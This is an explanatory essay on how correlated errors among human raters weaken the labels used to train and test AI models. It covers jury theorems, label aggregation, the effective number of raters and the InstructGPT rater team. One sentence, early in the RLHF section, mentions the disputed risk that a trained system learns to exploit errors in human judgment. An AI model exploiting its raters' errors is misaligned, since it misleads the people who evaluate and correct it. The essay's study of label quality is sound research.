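# Correlated labels from human raters: small pools, shared backgrounds, vendor training and common guidelines

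## What does it mean for raters to make the same mistake?

AI developers pay people called raters (also annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to judge text, images and the outputs of AI models, and use the judgments to train and test models. Any one rater can misread an item or press the wrong button, so developers often give the same item to several raters and take agreement as a sign that the label is right. But if the raters share something that pushes them toward the same wrong answer, such as a training session or a badly worded instruction, five matching labels may carry little more information than one. The raters' errors are then correlated, meaning that different raters get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance, given each rater's error rate.

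### How labels become training data

Most labels for language models are either preference labels or safety labels. A preference label records which of two or more outputs a rater considers better. For example, a rater might read a user's request with two candidate replies and pick one. A safety label records whether, or how, an output is harmful. For both, raters usually work from written guidelines with definitions and worked examples. When several raters label the same item, the developer combines their answers, by majority vote if the answers are categories and by averaging if they are scores.

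Developers use preference labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two steps. The developer first trains a reward model on the combined preferences of many raters, so that it can score any piece of text. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that this division lets the second step use material that no human has labelled. This is efficient, but it also means that a mistake in the labels can affect how the model handles text the raters never saw. The survey includes the possibility that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment among the method's disputed risks.

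Developers also use safety labels to test automatic filters. They compare a filter's verdicts with the raters' majority label and report the rate of agreement as accuracy. A filter that makes the same mistakes as the raters will score well on this test.

### Why several raters should beat one

The classic argument for asking more people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists its conditions. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The voters are also independent, so whether one is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If raters are each right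 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of five about 94 percent. The majority of five is wrong only when at least three raters make a mistake on the same item, which happens only occasionally when their mistakes are independent.

Now suppose that five raters are checking sentences for spelling, and that all five learned at school that the possessive "its" takes an apostrophe. They will all mark "The dog wagged its tail" as an error, so the majority label will be wrong. If one sentence in five contains the possessive, and the raters make no other mistakes, each of them is right 80 percent of the time, as before. But the majority is also right only 80 percent of the time, and that would still be true with five hundred raters who had learned the same rule.

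Nobody in this example copied from anybody else, but votes can be statistically dependent even when no voter influences another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Secret ballots, or separate desks for raters, prevent influence but don't remove common causes, which are things several people share that push their answers the same way. The encyclopedia's examples are shared evidence, shared concepts or methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) develops a version of Condorcet's theorem for shared evidence. Jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence rather than observing guilt or innocence directly, so misleading evidence misleads the whole jury. Raters are often in the same position. For example, when the developer shows them a reply cut out of a longer conversation, they all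 lack the same context.

Averaging labels reduces only the part of the error that differs from rater to rater. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from survey research and psychology to divide labelling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the rater, and passing states such as fatigue or distraction. When several people label the same item, errors from passing states mostly cancel, and errors from lasting tendencies cancel if those tendencies differ. Errors from difficulty do not cancel, as when two raters in the paper's example make the same mistake about an ambiguous claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The three-part equation has no separate term for a cause that a group of raters shares. If everyone on a project had learned the same wrong rule, an analyst using the equation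 would tend to attribute the resulting mistakes to difficult items.

### Weighing raters by their accuracy

Majority voting gives careless and careful raters equal weight. The best-known alternative comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often each observer makes errors in compiling a patient's record, without knowing the true answers. Their procedure starts with a rough guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

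*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) applies the model to language data and works through a small example. Category 1 covers 20 percent of items and category 2 covers the other 80 percent. Two mediocre raters choose category 1 for an item, and a more accurate rater chooses category 2. The weight for category 1 is its frequency multiplied by the probability that each rater would give the answer they gave if category 1 were true, which is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. For category 2, the weight is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Dividing this by the sum of the two weights gives category 2 a probability of 89 percent, although the majority voted for category 1.

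The multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, the assumption that once the true label is known, one rater's label gives no information about another's. The spelling raters violate this assumption because whenever one of them marks a correct sentence as wrong, the other four do too.

Violations of the independence assumption make the result far too confident. Suppose five raters each label harmful and harmless outputs correctly 80 percent of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. If all five answer "harmful", each answer multiplies the odds by four, so the model gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the output is harmful. If a single shared rule had fixed all five answers, the correct odds would be 4 to 1. The estimates of the raters' skill also become less accurate, because the procedure has no outside reference. A sixth spelling rater who knew the correct rule would disagree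 with the other five on a fifth of the sentences, and the procedure would probably score her as the inaccurate one. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that in the extreme case, where too many raters always answer wrongly, the model cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Taking the common cause into account as well as the true label restores independence but creates another difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a basic tension in jury theorems. On sentences with a possessive "its", raters who share the wrong rule may well make their remaining slips independently of one another. But they are wrong on those sentences far more often than right, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

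Inter-rater agreement, the usual check on label quality, has the same weakness, because two raters who make the same mistake also agree. In the standard procedure that Passonneau and Carpenter describe, two or more raters independently label a sample, and once they agree often enough, a single rater labels each remaining item. Two raters who are each 80 percent accurate on a yes-or-no task, and who err independently, will agree on the wrong answer 4 percent of the time. Two of the spelling raters do so 20 percent of the time. Correcting the agreement score for chance does not help, because the correction depends on how often each rater gives each label, not on which labels are right. Passonneau and Carpenter also report that raters marking names in a real collection of texts tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed in error more often than one would otherwise expect.

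### Wrong by what standard?

The spelling example is easy because anyone can look up the correct answer. Labels for AI systems often have no such answer. Before we can call a label an error, we have to state its target standard, meaning what the label should record. This might be a fact, a written policy, or the judgment of a stated population.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a healthy adult can take up to four grams of paracetamol a day, and a rater marks the reply as harmful. Whether the rater is mistaken depends on what the label should report. If it should report whether the dose is dangerous for the person described, the rater is wrong, since four grams is the usual daily maximum in adult dosing advice. If it should report whether the reply is harmful under the developer's policy, and that policy classes as harmful any reply that states a drug dose without telling the user to consult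 a doctor or pharmacist, the rater is right. If it should report what most adults in a given country would think, the rater is wrong if a survey finds that 70 percent of them consider the reply acceptable, but a survey in another country could reverse that.

The population standard has a respectable history outside computing. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a formal method for anthropologists who question members of a culture and get conflicting answers. They wanted to recover the "correct cultural response", the answer that belongs to the group's shared knowledge. Agreement among informants counts as evidence for that answer only if they answer independently, a condition the paper states in brackets.

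Once the standard is fixed, we can separate correlated error from two things that resemble it. The first is intended conformity. If five raters all apply the paracetamol policy and all mark the reply as harmful, their labels will be correlated, but the guidelines are meant to produce that agreement. In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) note that guidelines are supposed to prime raters, and they rightly reserve the term "guideline bias" for the unintended effects of the wording and examples. If every worked example in the drug policy concerned painkillers, and raters therefore overlooked replies about insulin, that would be a shared error by the policy's own standard.

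Raters can also differ in their values. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, Chew and colleagues allow for a version of their model in which the true label varies from rater to rater, so two people can disagree without either being mistaken. Similarly, a group of like-minded raters may all give a joke the same label, each accurately reporting their own view. But if the developer presents that label as the judgment of the general public, and the public is divided, the label is wrong by that standard. The error comes from generalizing from these raters to the public, so more careful work by the raters would not correct it.

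### Where the common causes come from

Four things can lead raters to make the same mistakes even when they don't use AI tools. The rater pool, the group from which a dataset's raters come, may be so small that a few people's habits affect much of the data. Raters may share a background, such as a nationality, a first language or a political outlook, that leads them to interpret an item the same way. A vendor, the company that recruits, trains and manages raters for a developer, may select people who answer its screening test in the same way and then train them toward the same answers. Finally, all the raters work from the same definitions in the guidelines, including any bad ones.

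The suspicion that raters may agree for the wrong reasons is older than computers. In *Experimental Comparison of a Statistical and a Case History Technique* (1931), the sociologist Samuel Stouffer reported on four judges who had read 238 students' accounts of their experiences with alcohol and Prohibition and rated each student's attitude. The judges agreed remarkably well, but all four were graduate students in sociology at the University of Chicago, chosen by a faculty committee, and Stouffer feared that this had made agreement too easy. So he gave 99 of the accounts to two laymen from opposite camps, the superintendent of the Illinois Anti-Saloon League and the secretary of an association opposed to Prohibition. They agreed with each other almost as closely as the sociologists had. Shared training apparently did not explain the sociologists' agreement, though two men and one fairly simple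 question cannot settle much. Using raters who lack a common background is still a sound way to check whether that background explains the agreement.

In *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging* (1996), Ratnaparkhi trained a program to assign grammatical categories to words, using Wall Street Journal articles that people had tagged by hand. The program often mistagged certain words, such as "about", which can be a preposition or an adverb. Giving it extra information about the difficult words raised accuracy only from 96.43 to 96.49 percent. When Ratnaparkhi plotted the human tags for "about" article by article, he found that the pattern changed exactly where one rater's work ended and another's began. Training and testing on a single rater's articles raised accuracy to 97.04 percent. He correctly took this as a sign of more consistent data, but the tags were not necessarily more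 correct, since a program that has learned one rater's habits will score well on that rater's tags whether or not those tags are right.

Survey researchers have measured a similar effect for decades. An interviewer who words a question oddly, or prompts for a certain answer, can nudge all their respondents in the same direction. This correlation is among the many answers one interviewer collects, whereas correlated raters make the same mistake on one item, but in both cases there are fewer independent sources than answers. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) trace this work back to the early 1960s in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*. The correlations are usually tiny, with median values below 0.02. Yet a correlation of 0.02, with 50 interviews per interviewer, almost doubles the variance of a survey's average.

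## How much is lost when raters share a cause of error?

When correlation nearly doubles the variance of a survey's average, 50 interviews are only as precise as roughly 25 independent ones. Survey researchers use this calculation for interviewers, and it also works for raters with correlated errors. It gives the effective number of raters, which is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise.

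### The effective number of raters

Suppose n raters answer the same yes-or-no items, and write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Call the variance of one rater's ones and zeros v, and the correlation between any two raters r, so that each pair has a covariance of rv. Averaging across raters gives the share of them who got an item wrong. The variance of that share is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

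variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent raters the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If some pairs of raters are more alike than others, r is the mean over all pairs. Using this mean is exact when the raters all have the same error rate.

With 40 raters and a mean correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 40 / 4.9, or about 8. Hiring more raters barely helps, because the variance of the average equals rv + (1 − r)v / n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows. The effective number therefore never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 here.

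| Raters | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

The idea that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones is well established. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked it out mainly for estimates with normally distributed errors, and found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low". Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the formula above for yes-or-no votes by any group of fallible problem-solvers, whether people or programs.

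At a correlation of 0.1, a developer who asks three or five people about each item loses a modest amount. The loss is larger when the developer adds more raters to increase certainty. Using 40 raters instead of 5 costs eight times as much but raises the effective number of raters by a factor of only 2.3.

Because the formula relies on correlation, it only captures errors that vary from item to item. If every rater scores every reply exactly one point too harmful on a five-point scale, r doesn't change, but the average is still a point too high.

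### The voting floor

The effective number measures how much an average fluctuates. Developers who use majority votes care more about how often the majority is wrong, and a shared cause of error can increase that rate by more than they would predict from the effective number.

Aksu lets S stand for everything the raters have in common when they judge an item, such as their training or a guideline that covers the item badly. Once S is fixed, the raters are independent, and each is right with the same probability, p(S). Condorcet's reasoning applies separately to each value of S. As raters are added, the majority converges on the right answer if p(S) is above one half and on the wrong one if it is below. Over all items, the majority's error rate therefore tends to the probability that p(S) is below one half. (The theorem excludes the case where p(S) is exactly one half.) This limit is the voting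 floor, and adding raters from the same group does not lower it.

Adding raters can overcome milder correlation. Suppose the shared factor makes some items harder, so that each rater's accuracy on them drops from 90 to 60 percent. The raters' errors are correlated because they cluster on the hard items, but each rater is still right more often than wrong on every item, so the majority vote of a large enough pool will get the hard items right too. A majority vote of five raters errs less than 1 percent of the time when each is 90 percent accurate, while at 60 percent accuracy it takes about 130 raters to do as well.

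How often a shared factor misleads most raters depends on how that factor is distributed, which has to be measured or assumed. In one standard model that Aksu considers, each rater has a hidden score, the sum of a shared part and a private part that both follow a bell curve, and errs when the score is too high. Because a bell curve has no upper limit, the shared part is occasionally large enough to mislead most of the group. Any positive correlation therefore produces a floor, a share of items that the majority gets wrong however many raters are added. For raters who are right 80 percent of the time, the floor is about 0.4 percent of items if the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.1, and about 6 percent if the correlation is 0.3. Other models with the same amount of correlation have no floor.

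### A worked example

In a hypothetical safety task, raters mark replies as harmful or harmless, and one rule in the guidelines misleads them on a tenth of the items. Each rater is right only 35 percent of the time on those items and 85 percent of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80 percent, so someone checking raters one at a time would see nothing unusual.

A majority of five raters is wrong on 2.7 percent of the ordinary items and 76.5 percent of the affected ones. Since 90 percent of items are ordinary and 10 percent are affected, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 76.5, or about 10 percent. If the same raters were each right 80 percent of the time on every item, independently, the majority would be wrong on 5.8 percent.

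The table adds a third task for comparison. This task has no misleading rule, but half of its items are easy (95 percent accuracy) and half are hard (65 percent), so overall accuracy is again 80 percent.

| Raters per item | Majority error, 80% on every item | Majority error, misleading rule on a tenth | Majority error, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 12.7% | 14.5% |
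| 5 | 5.8% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| 101 | under 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

With the misleading rule, 101 raters do no better than five, although the error dips slightly in between. Going from five raters to eleven nearly eliminates mistakes on ordinary items, which outweighs the damage on the affected items, where the majority is wrong more often. Adding more raters after that barely helps on ordinary items, and the error climbs back toward 10 percent as the majority gets more of the affected items wrong.

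The misleading rule raises inter-rater agreement. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. With 80 percent accuracy on every item, they agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time. With the misleading rule, they agree on 74.5 percent of ordinary items and 54.5 percent of affected ones, which averages to 72.5 percent. A manager who compared the two projects by inter-rater agreement would prefer the one whose majority labels are wrong nearly twice as often.

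Unanimous labels also become less trustworthy. When five raters all agree, they are wrong about once in 1,000 times if their errors are independent, but about once in 35 with the misleading rule.

We can calculate the correlation between two raters' errors from how often both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of items. With the misleading rule, both are wrong on 6.25 percent, which is 2.25 points more. Dividing 0.0225 by the variance of a single rater's errors, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a correlation of about 0.14.

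The task with easy and hard items has the same error correlation and the same 72.5 percent agreement as the other task. With five raters per item, its majority labels are slightly less accurate. But as more raters are added, its majority error rate approaches zero, because rater accuracy isn't below one half on any item. With 101 raters per item, the effective number of raters is 6.7 for both tasks, yet the majority is wrong on 0.05 percent of items in this task and 10 percent in the other. So a developer can't tell from the raters' accuracy, agreement and error correlation whether hiring more of them would help. The developer also needs to know whether there are items on which most raters are wrong, and finding those items requires correct answers from another source.

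### Counting one cause twice

Most methods that weight raters by their accuracy, such as the Dawid-Skene model, still assume conditional independence, meaning that raters' errors are unrelated once the true label is known. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) classes the Dawid-Skene model as a "naive Bayes" model, which treats every clue as separate evidence, so it counts a source twice when two clues come from it.

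In a hypothetical example, three raters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, judge whether replies are harmful, and half of the replies are. Ana and Ben learned the task in the same training session and always give the same answer, which is right 80 percent of the time. Chloe trained elsewhere and is right 90 percent of the time. *Max-MIG* (2019) describes a situation similar to Ana and Ben's, in which several junior experts have taken advice from the same senior expert and make highly correlated mistakes.

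Ana and Ben answer "harmful" and Chloe answers "harmless". A method that assumes independence multiplies the odds by four for Ana and by four again for Ben, then divides by nine for Chloe. The result is 16 to 9, or a 64 percent chance that the reply is harmful. But Ben's answer adds no information to Ana's. The correct odds are 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance, so the method picks the less likely label even though it has the right accuracy for every rater.

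Partial dependence also weakens the evidence. Suppose Ben automatically gives Ana's answer on half of the items and judges the rest himself. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5. Their two matching answers multiply the odds that the reply is harmful by 6 rather than 16, and the chance that it is harmful is 40 percent. In this example, any correlation above about 0.22 makes "harmless" the better label.

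*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a more extreme example with three AI models as judges, two of which tend to vote alike. For one combination of votes, assuming independence gives a label a 97 percent chance of being correct, when the true chance is 4 percent. The numbers are contrived, since two of the three judges are wrong more often than right and the combination occurs only about once in 400 items. The paper's more important general result covers groups in which every judge is better than chance. Under some patterns of dependence, a method that assumes independence keeps mislabeling a fixed share of items however many judges vote, while a method that used the true pattern would approach zero error on the same votes.

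In practice, the developer doesn't know which raters share a cause of error. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the usual methods of combining labels on nine AI models that judged how one sentence relates to another. With independent errors, the majority should have been right on about 94 percent of 1,000 items, but it was right on only 72.0 percent. The Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7 percent, and weighting each judge by accuracy measured against the reference answers reached 72.2 percent. These figures can't be applied to people, whose errors may be less alike. But the methods use the same formulas for human raters, and a weight based on a rater's individual accuracy contains no information about which other raters share a cause of error.

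Splitting a hard question into simple ones doesn't remove the problem either. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) describes a scheme in which, instead of naming a dog's breed, one worker says whether the dog is small and another says whether its nose is snub. A program then picks the breed that best fits all the answers, so it can tolerate some mistakes. The scheme usually beat majority voting, but it performed worse in a model where workers draw on common sources of information, and its advantage over majority voting was smaller there than when workers' observations were independent.

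### An estimate for human raters

The most direct recent figure for the correlation among human raters comes from the same paper by Kohli, who wanted a human comparison for the AI judges. It relies on ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal built to study disagreement in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). They collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

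The dataset has three parts, two of which take their items from the older collections SNLI and MNLI. In those two, the rater reads a short text and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the rater chooses which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled hundred, and counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority of the hundred. Under the formula for the effective number, a panel of ten was equivalent to 5.8 independent raters on the MNLI items, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These figures imply mean error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, which would limit a panel of any size to about 12, 8 and 6 effective raters.

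These numbers roughly indicate that errors on ambiguous language tasks are far from independent. But the simulation captures only one source of correlation. It made a fresh draw from the item's pool for each label, as if the raters were interchangeable, so two simulated raters err together only because some items have more dissenting labels than others, as with the easy and hard items in the worked example.

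The simulation can't show whether raters fall into clusters. Suppose 60 of the 100 labels on an item are "definitely correct" and 40 are "neither". All 100 raters may have found it a close call, or 60 may have learned one reading of "definitely" and 40 another, with each group unanimous. The pooled counts are the same in both cases. If the developer picks ten people at random from the whole pool, the difference may not matter much. But if the developer hires ten people through one vendor and they all belong to the group of 40, all ten will answer "neither", while the simulation would predict about six "definitely correct" labels and four "neither".

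A second limitation is that the "correct" label is defined as whatever most of the 100 raters chose. The majority can therefore never be counted as wrong, so the voting floor is zero by construction. If most of the pool makes the same mistake, that mistake becomes the right answer, and the raters who avoided it are recorded as wrong.

The raters in this pool may share some habits, because they all passed the same test and received the same corrections. Nie and colleagues report that every rater first had to answer five easy items correctly, a test that 40 percent of candidates failed for the SNLI and MNLI parts. Those who passed then labelled 10 to 12 training items and saw the expected answer whenever they gave a different one. About one in ten of the real items was a hidden check with the same kind of correction, and raters whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75 percent were blocked.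 This was a sensible way to exclude careless workers, since agreement could not serve as a quality measure in a study of disagreement.

Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed, so the estimates for those two parts describe contested cases. For the AlphaNLI part, they used the entire development set of the source collection, which contains the items researchers use to check a model while building it.

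Kohli notes that the human figures are about twice those for the AI judges (2.2 to 2.5) and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to AI. The calculation doesn't establish this, because it compared nine real AI judges, with all their shared habits, to ten simulated humans who had no shared habits except those reflected in the item totals. The answer key also came from the humans' own pool.

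The effective number also depends on what the raters are supposed to report, so "ten raters are worth five" means little unless that is stated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used ChaosNLI to compare AI panels with the full spread of human answers rather than with the majority answer. By that standard, a panel of 32 AI models was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels, depending on the part of the dataset. Their human labels were again independent draws from each item's pool. Ten such draws are worth exactly ten, by construction, for estimating how opinion divides on an item, but only four to six, by Kohli's formula, for recovering the majority answer.

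Pooling labels may hide differences between groups of raters, as one SNLI item suggests. A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and raters must decide whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters said it definitely did, but 93 of the 100 new raters said it was uncertain. If both groups had come from the same population, a majority of the original five would choose "definitely" only about three times in 1,000. This could easily be luck, because SNLI's development set has about 10,000 items and Nie and colleagues picked this one as an illustration. The original raters may instead have picked up a looser idea of what "definitely" requires, but the label counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

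A proper estimate for human raters would first need an identifier for each rater and a record of their recruitment method, vendor, training and guideline version. ChaosNLI provides only total counts per item. The safety datasets DICES-990 and DICES-350 identify individual raters, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026).

The same people would also have to label many of the same items. In ChaosNLI, between 1,600 and 1,900 people contributed to each part, so the average rater labelled 80 to 90 items. If the items were assigned at random, two raters would have only about five in common, far too few to measure the correlation between them. Kohli's estimate for the AI judges stabilized after about 200 shared items.

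With such data, a researcher could compare pairs of raters from the same vendor or training session with pairs from different ones, on the same items. Hard items produce some correlation even between people who have nothing in common, so the researcher would measure how much more correlated the pairs with a shared vendor or session are. This comparison would still miss any cause that affects everyone, such as a flawed definition in guidelines that all the vendors use. To catch that, the researcher would need reference answers from outside the pool, for example from the people who wrote the policy, or from a factual check where the label is a matter of fact.

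## How few people produce the labels?

Measuring correlated errors requires a record of who labelled which items, and developers rarely publish one. Some have reported how many people labelled their data, and the numbers can be small. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that the company trained in 2022 to follow instructions. At one stage of a similar project at Anthropic that year, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80 percent of the data.

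### How one person's habit spreads through a dataset

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, each between a reply written as a bulleted list and a reply in ordinary paragraphs. One rater always picks the list. The other raters have no overall preference, so lists win half of their comparisons. If the first rater labels 24 percent of the items, lists win 62 percent of all comparisons (0.24 × 100 + 0.76 × 50). A reward model trained on this data can't separate one person's preference from a general one, so it will learn to score lists somewhat higher. If 1,000 people had shared the work equally, the same rater would have raised the lists' share of wins from 50 percent to only 50.05 percent.

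In a large pool, habits also partly cancel, because some other rater dislikes lists. How well they cancel depends on how evenly the raters share the work. Suppose every rater has a personal leaning toward or against lists, that these leanings are unrelated to each other, and that they have variance s². The leaning of the whole dataset is the average of the personal ones, weighted by each rater's share of the labels. Its variance is s² times the sum of the squared shares. For n raters with equal shares, that sum is 1/n, so in general

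effective number of raters = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If one of 1,000 raters supplies 24 percent of the labels and the rest share the remainder equally, the effective number of raters is about 17. Recruiting more people to share the remainder would barely change that number, because the one rater's 24 percent share limits it to 1/0.24², or about 17.4.

The earlier formula for the effective number is for several raters who label the same item, while this one is for raters who each label many items. Both problems can occur together. If the raters' leanings also have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, perhaps because of a shared background, the effective number in this example drops from 17 to between 6 and 7.

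### Testing a model on people it has not seen

The figure of 24 percent comes from OpenBookQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied it along with CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple-choice, and MNLI, which supplied items for ChaosNLI. Raters wrote the examples in all three datasets. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, an average of about 65 each, but one of them wrote about 1,300, or 24 percent of the total.

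Geva and colleagues trained the language model BERT on each collection twice, once as usual and once with a code added to every example to identify its writer. The code contains no information about the question, yet accuracy rose on all three collections. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. The model could also often recognize the writers from their text alone. It identified the most prolific OpenBookQA writer with a score of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The MNLI writers were harder to recognize, with scores below 0.5.

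In their main experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether the model could handle examples from new contributors. They set aside all the examples written by five occasional contributors, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on those five contributors' examples. They compared the result with an ordinary random split of the same size, in which the same contributor's work can appear in both the training and test data. They did this with five different groups of contributors for each collection.

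| Collection | Writers | Examples | Accuracy without and with writer's code | Change in accuracy on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% and 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% and 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% and 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups. Results were mixed on the other two collections, and the CommonsenseQA figures varied too much between runs for any single figure to be informative.

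Accuracy could also drop because the unseen writers wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out all the work of one prolific writer, then moved 10 to 30 percent of it into the training data while keeping the total size constant. If the questions were just hard, seeing a few more of them shouldn't help much. But for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked examples of the writer's habits. For MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which the paper attributes to the collection's size and more even distribution of work. The check is convincing for prolific writers, but it didn't cover the occasional contributors whose work produced the largest drops.

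These numbers don't transfer directly to preference labels. Choosing between two replies leaves less room for personal style than writing a question, which involves choosing the topic, the wording and the wrong answers. However, raters on preference projects often write text too. At Anthropic, the raters wrote the user's side of the conversations they judged. At OpenAI, raters wrote about a fifth of the prompts used to train the InstructGPT reward model. They also wrote nearly nine tenths of the prompts for an earlier training stage, along with the answers that the model learned to imitate in that stage.

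### The InstructGPT team

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they kept the team small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people who do the work full-time.

Nineteen members of the team answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, or about four, four and three people. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. More than half of the team didn't answer, so the survey gives only a rough picture.

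The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. If 40 people had shared them equally, each would have handled about 830. A contractor ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine outputs produces 36 pairs, but without ties, the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28, so the 36 pairs aren't separate pieces of evidence.

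Because of this dependence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. It fitted the training data too closely and did worse on new comparisons. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This deals with the dependence within a ranking, but the hundreds of rankings by one person still share that person's habits.

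For cost reasons, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor. A second contractor's label could have revealed a personal habit in the first's labelling.

Whether 40 people are too few depends on what their labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have some authority, as representatives of the population, to decide how the system should behave.

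A small, well-briefed team is well suited to extending the designers' judgment, and may do it better than thousands of strangers. It is a poor substitute for a representative sample, which Coyne considers essential if raters are to have authority. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and they don't present these as human values in general. But a contractor's personal taste for lists is an error even when a project aims only to extend the designers' judgment.

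### Did the model only fit its own raters?

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the particular people who supplied the training data. They hired a second group of raters who had produced none of it, and these held-out raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original team.

They also ran a test much like Geva and colleagues', but on preference labels. They divided the original raters into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four of them, and checked how well it predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters they had been trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by unseen raters. The researchers conclude that the models weren't simply overfitting to the training raters.

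That conclusion is reasonable for individual habits. A drop of 2.8 points is small compared with the drops on OpenBookQA, and suggests that most of what the reward model learned from four groups also applied to the fifth. But neither test can detect a habit that everyone shares. Suppose all 40 contractors favour longer replies, whether or not the extra length helps. A reward model trained on labels from 32 of them will learn to favour length, which will also help it predict the other eight contractors' choices, so the shared habit causes no drop, however strong it is.

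The five groups had all passed the same screening test, gone through the same training and asked the same researchers for help in a shared chat room. The held-out raters are a somewhat better check because they had not taken the screening test. However, they came from the same vendors and presumably judged the outputs by the same guidelines. If a vendor tends to recruit people with similar habits, the held-out raters will share those habits with the five groups.

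The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. The original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. Two groups of raters could disagree about many pairs of similar outputs and still both favour InstructGPT by a wide margin. A stricter test would have used raters from an unrelated vendor and compared two versions of InstructGPT of nearly equal quality.

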